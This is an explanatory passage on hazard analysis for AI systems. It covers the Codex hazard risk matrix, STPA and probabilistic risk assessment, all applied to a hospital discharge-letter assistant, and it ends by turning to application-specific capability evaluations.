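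- **Direct harm:** the model's output contributes to physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of an important service, or a violation of someone's rights.
- **Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation:** the output is a significant cause of someone harming others or themselves, or taking part in extremism.
- **Discriminatory harm:** the output helps to perpetuate systemic harm against a group of people.
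- **Consequential error:** the output leads people or institutions into misjudgements that damage someone's quality of life. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating doesn't count.

The severity categories run from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor). Category 1 includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, critical, includes injuries or discrimination that may put several people in hospital, and consequential errors that affect many people. Category 3, major, covers an injury or consequential error affecting a few people. Category 4 covers harm with no long-term effect. The categories overlap because the team put "direct harm" in category 1 without a threshold, and its definition of direct harm includes emotional injury. Taken literally, these definitions would rank an upsetting message with a death, so an assessor has to use judgment.

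Likelihood has five letters: A for frequent, B for probable, C for occasional, D for remote and E for improbable. A hazard's severity number and likelihood letter together make its hazard risk index, such as 2B, and the index determines what managers should do:

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Frequent** | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
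| **B Probable** | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| **C Occasional** | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| **D Remote** | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
| **E Improbable** | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company should stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk. Managers only have to review hazards in the next class, and hazards in the last class need no review. A fatal hazard is never placed in the last class, however unlikely it is.

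The grouping is much older than language models. A sample matrix in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) sorts the 20 codes into the same four classes. It also gives example probabilities for the letters. A means more than one in ten, B goes down to one in 100, C to one in 1,000 and D to one in a million, and E covers anything rarer.

The sample matrix does not specify a unit for these probabilities, and the choice of unit can change the decision. Suppose the hospital's assistant causes one death in every 1.5 million letters. That probability is level E when measured per letter, so the hazard is rated 1E and is acceptable with review. But the assistant drafts 182,500 letters a year, so the chance of at least one death in a year is about 11%. The same hazard is rated 1A when measured per year, and the hospital should switch the assistant off. The gap between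 the per-letter and yearly probabilities would be wider for an API with millions of users. The Department of Defense warns that its sample matrices do not fit every programme.

### Two rows of the Codex table

Khlaaf and colleagues published a short, simplified sample of their ratings. The first row concerns help with building safety-critical systems. In its scenario, someone gives Codex a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex successfully writes part of it. Hostile states or political groups could then build such systems more easily and kill civilians and soldiers, so the team rated the severity 1. They rated the likelihood E because Codex could not yet handle more than tightly specified problems or narrow tasks. The combined rating is 1E, which is acceptable with management review.

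The team proposed that OpenAI limit how many requests each user makes and limit Codex's writing of nested and helper functions, the skill that had looked like an early sign of something bigger. With these controls, the rating becomes 3E, but the decision doesn't change because the risk is still acceptable with management review.

The team lowered the severity and left the likelihood unchanged, which is odd because a limit on requests would seem to make the harm less likely, not less severe. A missile would be just as deadly if its builder had to wait for the code. The likelihood was already rated E, the lowest letter, so the team could not have lowered it. The table includes no reason for the lower severity, but perhaps the team thought that a builder who got only fragments of code would end up with something less dangerous.

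The second row concerns biased code. A programmer uses Codex to write software that classifies people by gender or another sensitive characteristic. Codex suggests code that assumes there are only two genders, and the finished application misgenders people. The team rated this 2B, unacceptable, and noted that they had considered how the harm is distributed as well as its severity and probability. Their controls were rules on use and access, blocking some outputs, documenting the model's limits and curating the training data. These moved the rating to 2C, undesirable, which leaves the decision to senior managers instead of requiring operations to stop.

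The team apparently did not know whether the controls justified changing the rating by a letter, since they write that how far each control reduces the index "is still an open question". They listed red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs, and continuous evaluation as ways to verify the controls. Until someone does that work, the 2C rating is closer to a forecast than a finding. Because the table is only a sample, it doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gave to the rating when it released the model.

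The capability tests were also much less useful for this row than for the first. None of the six attributes concerns social bias. The word "fairness" appears under concurrency, where it means that every process gets its turn to run. Chen and colleagues had found separately that Codex could produce code reflecting stereotypes about gender, race and other characteristics, but that finding is about what the model tends to write.

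A third row, on buggy code, has the same ratings as the second, 2B before controls and 2C after. When a programmer's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to continue with worse code than it could write, and Chen and colleagues found that this gap grew with model size.

### The first row in 2026

Only the first row depends on something Codex could not do, and models have since learned to do much of it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the old version had 535,496 lines of code, and that up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on the port at a time while he monitored them. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code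 well would have needed about a year. The port introduced 19 known faults, which his team has fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The task was broad but tightly specified. The old program defined what every part of the new one should do, and the tests made more than a million checks. Claude also had some design work, such as dividing the code among about 100 separate parts, but most of the architecture already existed. Someone who wanted software for a new weapon would have no old program to copy and no tests to run. The port shows that Codex's limit on size has gone, but it is weaker evidence about the limit on vague, high-level requests.

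Other evidence supports this. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a shift from completing a few lines to writing code across whole repositories, with agents that also edit files and run commands. Closer to aerospace, Astu and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroGen*, used a language model to turn written mission requirements into working drone programs. They gave the model what they call guardrails, which include valid commands, flight constraints and information about the drone's surroundings. On missions that involved analysing what the drone found, the guardrails raised the success rate from 8% to 100%, at a cost of less than 50 cents a mission.

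There were only five such missions, and the programs combined ready-made navigation and sensing services, which is far from designing an aircraft. But a tester who tried the model without the guardrails would have concluded that it could hardly do the job. The reliability of an E based on failed tests depends on the testers' efforts to make the model succeed.

So the reason for the E has expired. If an assessor now chose D or C, the matrix would give these results:

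| Likelihood | Before controls | After controls, if they still reduce the severity to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1E: acceptable with review | 3E: acceptable with review |
| D | 1D: undesirable | 3D: acceptable with review |
| C | 1C: unacceptable | 3C: undesirable |

In 2022 the controls made no difference to the decision. At D or C the decision depends on them, and they are now less practical. A ban on helper functions would make a coding assistant useless for work like Sumner's. Limits on requests are harder to set when a legitimate project can generate 690 million tokens (short pieces of text) in 11 days, as his did. Chen and colleagues had expected rate limits and monitoring to manage the near-term threat from malicious software, but warned that these measures might not keep pace with more capable models.

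The 1E rating was a judgement about Codex based on evidence from 2022, so a rating like this needs a model and a date beside it. Khlaaf and colleagues came close to providing this. They wrote the capability limit in the same cell as the rating, listed continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities as the check, and warned that the risk "may increase as the model advances". A later assessor can see that the capability limit needs rechecking before anyone relies on the rating.

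### Who would try, and what would stop them?

It would be easy to read Sumner's account and change the E to a C. That would be a mistake too, because capability is only one of the things that determine the letter. For this hazard to kill anyone, a person has to want such a weapon and turn to the model for help, the provider's safeguards have to fail, the model has to do the work, and the rest of the project has to succeed. Roughly:

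likelihood of harm = how often people try × chance the safeguards fail × chance the model can do it × chance the rest of the project succeeds

Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, as in an event tree. In 2022 the third factor was close to zero, which made the product close to zero whatever the others were, so the team could justify an E without knowing anything about terrorists or missile factories. Now that the third factor is larger, the other three matter, and no coding test measures them. A capability evaluation can therefore rule out a hazard much more convincingly than it can show that the hazard is likely. The right letter might now be C, or it might still be E if everyone who tries lacks the engines, the explosives or a place to test them.

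Who is trying also matters. In their table, Khlaaf and colleagues refer to "state actors or others", while elsewhere they worry about malicious laymen who would gain the abilities of a state. A model probably gives little uplift, or improvement in the chance of success, to a government with its own aerospace engineers. A small group might get more help with the software but is much more likely to fail at everything else. The table has one row for both cases, though they could easily deserve different letters.

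At the hospital, the likelihood of harm also depends on more than the model. Suppose a new model makes half as many dose errors, but the doctors come to trust it and miss twice as large a share of them. The hospital would still send out just as many wrong letters. Khlaaf and colleagues call this kind of over-trust "falling asleep at the wheel", and Chen and colleagues expected it to become harder to prevent as models improved.

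Ordinary software also has no random failure rate from which to set the likelihood letter. In 1993, the Department of Defense recommended that a first assessment of software replace likelihood with the software's degree of control. The scale ranges from software that runs dangerous equipment with nobody able to intervene to software that neither controls such equipment nor supplies safety-critical information. The hospital could place its assistant on this scale on the first day. The assistant supplies safety-critical information to a doctor who can correct it, and it would move up the scale if the hospital began sending letters without a doctor's signature. This approach avoids inventing a likelihood letter, but it cannot distinguish a good assistant from a bad one in the same job.

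### Where the hazards came from

The matrix only rates hazards that somebody has already thought of. The team looked for hazards under six headings, which they called hazard sources: applications, alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what users intend), system design, regulation and law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They recommended that people with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law do this work together.

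In 2023 Khlaaf criticised her own 2022 framework. The sources, she wrote, were "too general to derive a systematic approach to identify hazards and harms", and the 2022 paper had left it unclear how to apply the method across many applications. The criticism seems right. For example, the framework lists "human health" under applications, but a hospital team already knows to worry about patients. The entry would not help the team decide where to look next or tell when it had looked everywhere.

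To fix this, she built the search around the operational design domain. For each application, assessors consider the users, the parts of the system that could give rise to harm, the legally protected characteristics of the people affected, the organisation's assets, and how these interact. In the hospital, combining "input data" with "language" is a better prompt than "human health" because it might lead someone to ask what happens when a patient's medicine history came through an interpreter. She wanted a separate assessment for each intended use, which is manageable for discharge letters but daunting for a general-purpose API. She revised the severity categories and kept the same index, but left the choice of likelihood outside the scope of her paper.

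Her objections later went further. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West, calls capability evaluations "a weak substitute" for the military's established ways of testing whether a system is fit for its purpose. She objects to stopping at these evaluations, which is consistent with the 2022 paper, where they were only a starting point for a hazard analysis.

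### Who reads the outputs?

The Codex method also depended heavily on experts, who had to read the model's outputs and decide what they showed about each attribute. Khlaaf acknowledges in a 2022 summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that both the evaluation and the risk assessment need this manual work. The results were phrases such as "encouraging results" and "struggles", which a second expert might have applied differently and which are hard to compare with results for a later model. If a new version "struggles" with six variables, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to change a letter.

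Reading the code was feasible when the output was a single function, but Sumner's port added about a million lines. He read many of them himself, but for most of the checking he relied on the existing tests and on other copies of Claude, which he told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught serious mistakes, including code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible but released memory that another part of the program was still using. This kind of checking works when somebody has already written a million tests that define the right behaviour. An assessor who wants to know whether a model can design something new has no such tests, and may have far more code to read than the Codex team did.

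## Can a hazard analysis start without a list of failure modes?

It can, if the analysts start from the harm. A hospital knows what it wants to prevent and which people and programs could prevent it, even though it may not know how its AI assistant will fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works back from unwanted outcomes to the actions that could cause them. A newer method, Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI, starts from a standard list of what an AI system can do and whom it can affect, then adds estimates of likelihood. With either method, analysts can find hazards before anyone knows why a model makes mistakes, but they have more trouble working out which hazards matter most.

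### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in their STPA handbook a day when car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. Nobody could drive the rental cars ashore, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. Neither the ferries nor the devices had failed, so engineers who listed the ways each could break would have had no reason to anticipate the problem.

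STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, must keep a process within safe limits. Analysts work in four steps: define the losses, hazards and constraints; model who controls what; identify which control actions could be unsafe; and write scenarios that explain how those actions could come about. They look for causes, which may include broken parts, only in the last step.

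### What the hospital wants to prevent

For the discharge letters, two losses will do. A patient dies or suffers an injury (L-1), or somebody sees medical information they have no right to see (L-2). The hazards that could lead to them might be:

- **H-1:** a letter goes out with the wrong medicines or doses (L-1)
- **H-2:** a letter goes out without a test result or appointment that the family doctor needs to know about (L-1)
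- **H-3:** the family doctor has no letter when the patient needs treatment (L-1)
- **H-4:** a letter goes out with another patient's information in it (L-1, L-2)

None of these mentions the assistant. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard because doing so makes other causes easy to overlook. H-1 covers an assistant that misreads a dose, a nurse who typed the wrong dose a week earlier, and a doctor who mistakenly changes a correct draft. H-1 is still a hazard if a pharmacist usually catches such errors, because analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which the pharmacist misses them.

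The analysts turn each hazard into a safety constraint by stating its opposite. For example, every letter must give the right medicines and doses. They can also write constraints for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If a wrong letter has gone out, the hospital must find out and correct it before the patient comes to harm. Writing this constraint down is useful because many hospitals would then have to ask who is supposed to tell them about a wrong letter.

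### Who controls the letter?

The second step produces a diagram called a control structure. Commands run down it and feedback runs up. In the hospital it has three controllers:

| Controller | Control actions | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the rules and the time for checking; approve new versions of the model | How many errors the doctors catch and miss |
| Hospital doctor | Signs, corrects or rejects the draft | The draft, the record, what the patient says |
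| Assistant | Puts medicines, results and appointments into the draft | An accurate and current record |

The record system supplies information but makes no decisions, so the diagram shows it as an input. The ward staff who type into it could have their own row.

Each controller acts on its picture of the situation, which STPA calls a process model, and that picture may be wrong. A doctor may think the draft came from today's record when it came from yesterday's. Drawing the diagram can expose this kind of problem before the analysis goes further. Here, managers can see that a doctor signed a letter but not whether she read it, so they cannot tell from the signature whether their main safeguard works.

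The diagram places the doctor above the assistant because she can reject its draft. Leveson and Thomas warn that a line of control in the diagram does not mean anyone will obey it. Here, the more likely problem is that the doctor will not use her control. If she accepts every draft, the assistant effectively controls what the letter says, despite its lower position in the diagram.

### Ten unsafe control actions

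A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may not give it when it is needed, may give it when it is dangerous, may give it at the wrong time, or may continue it for too long or too short a time. The table lists these four ways for one action by each controller.

| Control action | Not given | Wrongly given | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant lists a medicine | Omits a blood thinner that the patient must keep taking | Lists methotrexate as daily when the patient takes it weekly | Lists the medicines before the last ward round changes them | Does not apply |
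| Doctor signs the letter | Leaves a correct letter unsigned after the patient has gone home | Signs when the draft has a wrong dose | Signs a week after the patient has gone home | Does not apply |
| Managers make a pharmacist check every letter as well | Do not require it when the supplier has just replaced the model | Require it when no pharmacist is on duty, so letters pile up | Introduce it a month after the new model | End it before the pharmacists have seen enough of the new model's drafts |

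An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. One from the middle row would read, "The doctor | gives | her signature | when the draft has a daily dose of a drug that the patient takes weekly | H-1." The context matters most because the hospital normally wants the doctor to sign.

Filling in this table required no knowledge of how a language model works. It has no "occurrence" or "causes" cells, which is where the hospital's FMEA failed. The bottom row also contains hazards that come from managers' decisions and would exist with any model, so a team going through the assistant's parts might easily miss them.

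Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". That seems right for types of action, but no such proof covers the contexts. "The assistant lists a medicine when it belongs to the patient's husband" fits under "wrongly given", yet knowing the category would not have led anyone to consider the husband's medicines. An aircraft's autobrake has a limited number of contexts, such as landing, taking off and taxiing, but the assistant's context is anything that staff have ever typed into a record. STPA gives the team better questions to ask about that text but does not reduce the amount of text they have to consider.

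### The doctor who signs without reading

In the last step, the analysts take an unsafe control action and explain how it could happen. They look for a failure of the controller itself, a flawed way of making decisions, an unsafe instruction from someone else, or a wrong process model, and then for the reasons behind it. Here is a scenario for the doctor who signs a wrong dose:

> A doctor signs about ten letters a day. For the first two weeks she compares every draft with the record and finds no wrong doses, so she believes that the assistant always copies doses correctly. The hospital requires her to check each letter, but her timetable leaves about a minute for it, and the screen doesn't show the medicine list beside the draft. Then a draft gives methotrexate 10 mg daily instead of weekly. She skims the first paragraph and signs. The managers see that doctors are signing letters faster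 than before and take this as a sign that the system works well. The letter goes out (H-1), the family doctor prescribes from it, and the patient takes the tablets every day and falls ill (L-1).

The doctor's belief is wrong but understandable. If one draft in 1,000 has a wrong dose, as in the earlier invented figures, she will see one every 100 working days on average. If she checks carefully for two weeks, she will very likely find no wrong doses and conclude that checking is unnecessary.

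The scenario explains why the doctor's check might become less reliable over time, and it suggests remedies. The hospital could display the record's medicine list next to the draft, make the doctor confirm the dose of each high-risk drug separately, and tell managers how many planted errors the doctors catch. The hospital could do the first immediately, without any research on language models.

A second kind of scenario starts with a safe action that a person or system then carries out badly. For example, the doctor changes "daily" to "weekly" and signs, but the letter software sends the version it saved before her correction. The patient gets the wrong dose even though the doctor corrected the model's mistake.

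The method is weakest when the controller is the model. Leveson and Thomas give an example in which an aircraft's automatic brakes do not come on because the brake controller wrongly registers the aircraft as airborne. They note that the scenario "needs to be finished", then add causes such as wheels that skid on a wet runway and so turn too slowly to signal a landing. For "the assistant lists methotrexate as daily", the hospital can fill in the causes that involve bad records and broken links. But if the record was clear and the assistant still got it wrong, nobody at the hospital can work out why by reasoning alone.

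### A sepsis alarm and a military search tool

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three real AI systems to see whether it would find anything new. The first was a Dutch project to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, in premature babies before the doctors suspected it. The second was a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically, and the third was a group of text-to-image tools that artists used to plan videos. For each system, the researchers looked separately at three parts of its development or use, which gave them nine control diagrams.

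They found that the steps carried over with few changes. Several of the problems they identified lay between people or teams:

- Developers often train a model on data that another group collected and processed earlier, with no route for feedback between the two groups.
- A doctor who does not understand why the sepsis alarm has gone off may order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis.
- The team preparing the sepsis data might include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection.
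- A reviewer may not have time to examine the image data and set safety requirements before the product's launch.

The sepsis alarm is supposed to come before a doctor suspects sepsis. If the model learned from variables that reflect that suspicion, it could score well on old records and still raise the alarm too late to be useful. Testing only the finished model's accuracy might miss this problem, but a careful tester could also catch it by checking what each variable meant and when staff recorded it.

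That caveat applies to the whole exercise. Rismani and colleagues plausibly argue that analyzing single components misses such problems, but they did not run a component-level analysis of the same three systems to check. They also found that the method is hard to apply to the inside of a language model, because developers do not control what the model learns and so cannot easily draw a useful control diagram of it.

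In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) examined a case closer to the hospital's. He considered a system that would answer officers' questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. One program turns text into numbers for searching, a second retrieves relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer. His example of a loss was a planning decision based on faulty information.

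He listed 17 unsafe control actions. Only four concern the language model itself, which may answer falsely, answer late, not answer, or share information it should not. The others include a search that misses a relevant passage, access for unauthorised people and a human who does not oversee the output. Testing the language model alone would therefore cover less than a quarter of the list.

Schulker then compared the list with published ways of measuring language models. Some were irrelevant to the losses he wanted to prevent, and he concluded that nothing in the literature of the time would help measure cyber and information-security risks. This comparison is probably the most practical result in either study, because a team can use it to decide which tests to skip and which to commission. However, a good FMEA of the same system, compared with the same metrics, might have exposed the same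 gaps.

Many of his entries would fit an FMEA form. "LLM provides non-factual response" names a component and a way it can fail, but leaves out the context that Leveson and Thomas regard as essential. The entries come from slides, so he may have shortened the wording to fit. Still, a team can easily apply STPA superficially and end up with the list of failure modes it had hoped to avoid.

### Searching from both ends

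STPA deliberately leaves out likelihood, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want to keep it in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They take the methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of rare disasters and adapt them for general-purpose AI systems, which have no comparable history of failures. They chose to cover many hazards roughly rather than a few precisely, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

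The PRA for AI project provides a taxonomy with four main categories to make sure that analysts look beyond the usual worries. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a page on the project's website, lists the headings under each category. The right-hand column below is an attempt to apply some of them to the hospital.

| Category | What it covers | One heading | A question it might prompt |
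|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Multilinguality | What happens to a note that a relative wrote in Portuguese? |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Life & Environmental Sciences | Might the assistant replace an unusual but correct dose with the usual one? |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings through which the system acts | Speed & Scale | How many wrong letters could go out before anyone noticed? |
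| Impact domains | Where the harm falls | Privacy & Security | Whose details could end up in somebody else's letter? |

These questions are useful, because a team that thinks the assistant only copies information might not think to ask about unusual doses. The taxonomy also has headings that a hospital can pass over quickly, such as "Global Biosphere Dynamics". Each heading contains clusters of hazards, which are divided into individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues say that these lower levels are illustrations, and that assessors have to add the hazards that fit their own system.

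They offer several ways to explore each heading further. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor holds everything else fixed and imagines one feature at its highest plausible level. For "Speed & Scale", the hospital might imagine the assistant writing letters for every ward in the region. Assessors also consider both competence and incompetence, because a system can do harm by succeeding at something nobody wanted or by failing at its intended task. The combination can be worse than either alone, as when the assistant puts a wrong dose in a fluent letter.

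The assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forwards, they start from a feature of the system. For example, the assistant can read free text, so it reads a note about the husband's medicines and adds one to the patient's list, the doctor signs, and the patient takes a drug not meant for her. Working backwards, they start from a harm, such as a patient having a stroke after she stops taking her blood thinner. The letter may have omitted the drug, the letter may have been right but arrived too late, or the doctor may have deleted the drug by mistake. The last two causes may have nothing to do with the model, so a team that worked only forwards from the model would probably have missed them.

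Wisakanto and colleagues suggest two familiar tools for this, event trees for the forward direction and fault trees for the backward one. The trees' contents are new, and can include a social step such as a doctor losing the habit of checking.

### The formula and the bands

To estimate how likely a pathway is, the assessors split it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give this as a simplified example:

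P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

The formula is worded for misuse, but nobody misuses the hospital's assistant, so the hospital needs different factors: the chance of a wrong dose in the draft, the chance that the doctor misses it, and the chance that a missed error injures the patient. With the invented figures from earlier, that is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/50, or one injury in 500,000 letters.

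An assessor places the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide. The likelihood has to refer to a stated period, such as a year, which avoids the problem with units in the Department of Defense's sample matrix. Oddly, no band covers probabilities between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. Severity has six bands, and a table combines the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

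The lowest severity band starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the next at 20 deaths. An injury that the patient survives therefore falls off the bottom of the scale. Suppose that one injury in ten is fatal, which is another invented figure. At 182,500 letters a year, the results would be:

| Drafts with a wrong dose | Chance of at least one death in a year | Likelihood band | Risk level |
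|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36% | 6 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% | 7 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 8 | 4 |

An assistant that makes five dose errors a day gets the same risk level as one that makes an error every two days, though no hospital would consider them equally safe. Because the scale has to extend to a top band that starts at 500 million deaths, it cannot also distinguish a good discharge assistant from a bad one. The hospital could keep the taxonomy and the tracing but use its own severity bands.

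Every row of the table depends on the share of drafts with a wrong dose, and tracing cannot provide that number. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to take such figures from tests where they can. In their example, testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor considers how closely the test resembled real conditions, then uses the result as partial evidence for one step of a pathway. They also accept arguments from inability, in which a test shows that a system lacks some skill the pathway requires. OpenAI's team used that argument to rate the weapons hazard improbable for Codex.

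### When analysts disagree

Two teams can analyse the same assistant and get different results, but with STPA the differences appear in what they write down. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' views and values affect the outcome. Their list of losses for the sepsis alarm includes damage to a doctor's reputation, which another team might have left out. Teams may also disagree about who controls whom. In the sepsis case, the answer depended on whether the hospital required doctors to follow the alarm. Leveson and Thomas are not very concerned about such disagreements because a later step usually reveals what an earlier one missed. For example, a team that draws a command as feedback will still ask what happens when that feedback is late.

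In PRA for AI, assessors also differ in their numerical estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues have them make these estimates independently. When the estimates are far apart, the assessors compare their assumptions and revise their estimates, in a procedure adapted from the Delphi technique for groups of experts. If they still disagree, they report the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

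Caution is a reasonable aim, but under this rule a large team will tend to report a higher risk than a small one for the same product. Suppose four assessors put the yearly chance of a death at 0.5%, 0.8%, 0.9% and 2%, and none of them changes their mind. The first three estimates would give risk level 3, but the fourth raises it to 4. A fifth assessor could raise the level further but could never lower it. Anyone comparing two assistants should check how many people assessed each.

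The headline figure has the opposite weakness, because it is the highest level of any single scenario. Ten independent scenarios, each with a 4% chance of a death in a year, together carry about a one in three chance of at least one death, but the headline figure is the same as for one of them. The full report also counts the scenarios at each level, and a hospital would do well to read that count first.

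Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible, that examples in the workbook may anchor people's judgement, and that there is little data to check estimates of rare events against. Experts who reviewed the framework suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. At the time of the paper, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests.

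### Cost and yield

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has turned out much cheaper than the traditional methods, but Rismani and colleagues list the time and expertise it requires among its limitations. Both may be right if Leveson and Thomas are comparing it with a full set of fault trees for an aircraft, and Rismani and colleagues with what AI developers usually do, which may be no hazard analysis at all. For the image tools alone, Rismani's team held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. PRA for AI can be done at eleven levels of detail, from a quick pass over the broad headings to a study of how individual features interact. Its developers warn that the more detailed levels may be too demanding for organisations with few staff or an urgent decision to make.

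Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. In some cases, they report, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only those using STPA identified its cause. This is a good way to test the methods, but the handbook gives no figures and refers readers to presentations at workshops on STPA and the accident model behind it. Leveson and Thomas also have an obvious interest in the result. The comparisons were made before the handbook was published in 2018, so they provide little evidence about language models.

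The three case studies and Schulker's slides can't fill this gap because they include no rival analysis of the same system. A hospital group could run such a comparison fairly cheaply. One team would apply FMEA to the discharge assistant and another would apply STPA, with the same number of hours and no contact between them. After six months, someone would compare both lists with the errors that doctors, pharmacists and patients had reported. Two teams for each method would be better, because people using the same method can produce very different lists, as the six medical physicists did. With only one team per method, nobody could tell whether a longer list came from the method or from the people.

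### Is the pharmacist's check worth it?

Leveson and Thomas say that a team can easily rank its results by the losses they lead to. This works when some results lead to deaths and others to late paperwork. All ten unsafe actions in the hospital's table can lead to a patient's injury or death, so this method ranks them equally.

For cheap remedies the tie doesn't matter. The hospital can put the medicine list beside the draft without knowing how often the assistant gets a dose wrong. The pharmacist's check is another matter. If it takes three minutes a letter, 500 letters need 25 hours of pharmacists' time a day, and the value of those hours depends on two numbers that are missing from the control structure:

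| Wrong drafts | Errors the doctors miss | Pharmacist hours per wrong letter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 10 |

The table assumes that the pharmacists catch everything the doctors miss. If the check takes ten hours of pharmacists' time for each wrong letter caught, most hospitals would probably fund it. If it takes 500 hours, the same pharmacists might prevent more harm by talking to patients before they go home. The hospital has good reasons from STPA to consider the check, but those reasons are the same in all three rows. To find out which row applies, it has to test the assistant on the hospital's own records and test how well the doctors catch errors in the assistant's drafts.

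## How is a capability evaluation built for one application?

The hospital has to decide for itself which records to test the assistant on, what counts as a mistake and how many mistakes are too many. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a trial programme in Singapore, much current testing covers the safety of the underlying models. Finished applications get less attention, although they can fail in more places because they connect a model to existing data and software.

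### The limits of the assistant's job

The hospital first writes down the assistant's operational design domain, the conditions under which it should work properly. According to NIST, the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership first proposed the idea for automated driving. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) sorts driving conditions into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed, objects on the road, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. The developer writes the description, and the car should be able to detect when it has left the domain. Testers create scenarios, such as a lane change at 15 mph on a straight road, by combining these conditions with manoeuvres, things the car must detect and possible faults.

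Boundaries cause trouble even for cars. Rain varies continuously, so a developer who allows "light rain" has to specify where light rain ends.

In 2023 Khlaaf extended the idea to AI systems in general. She objected that most assessments examined an AI system's general properties without considering where people would use it. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in bad weather. She pointed out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. She therefore thought it unproductive to begin by evaluating a general model for every conceivable task.

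She replaced the driving categories with five of her own. The right-hand column applies them to the hospital.

| Category | What it covers | Discharge-letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Drafting letters for adults leaving medical and surgical wards; no children, no maternity care, no advice on treatment |
| Users | People who use, check or supply data to the system, or whom it describes | The doctor who signs, the family doctor who reads, the patient |
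| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise | Ward notes, the link to the records, the model, the letter template, the doctor's screen |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race, pregnancy and others | A patient who gave her history through an interpreter |
| Assets | Data, equipment, money, staff | Patient records, doctors' time |

These categories don't set the limits by themselves. For example, "health status" reminds the hospital to consider illness, but the hospital still has to decide whether the assistant may write letters for patients on dialysis.

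Under "users", she lists nine roles a human in the loop may have, including correcting the system and providing accountability. A hospital could want the doctor's signature for either reason. If it mainly wants someone to be responsible for the letter, it shouldn't count the signature as a check on the doses.

Khlaaf's hazard template has one completed entry, for a program that looks for skin cancer in images. The hazard is that the training data did not adequately represent some groups of patients. The trigger is use of the program on skin that is not white, and the effect is a higher risk that it misses a cancer or calls it benign. She rates this 2B (critical and probable), which was "unacceptable" in the Codex matrix.

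The entry suggests a direct test, which is to count missed cancers separately for each range of skin tones. The rating is weaker because no measured rate supports the B. A missed skin cancer can also kill, which would make the severity 1 under her own definitions. That change would not affect the decision, because 1B is also unacceptable, but a measured likelihood might.

### From a hazard to a requirement

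The hospital already has four hazards from its STPA: wrong medicines or doses (H-1), a missing result or appointment (H-2), no letter when the family doctor needs it (H-3) and another patient's information (H-4). For each hazard, it now needs a requirement specific enough that two people could check it and agree on the result. For H-1, the requirement could be "Every medicine on the list agreed by two pharmacists appears in the draft with the same dose and frequency, and no other medicine appears." "The letter gives the right medicines" would be too vague.

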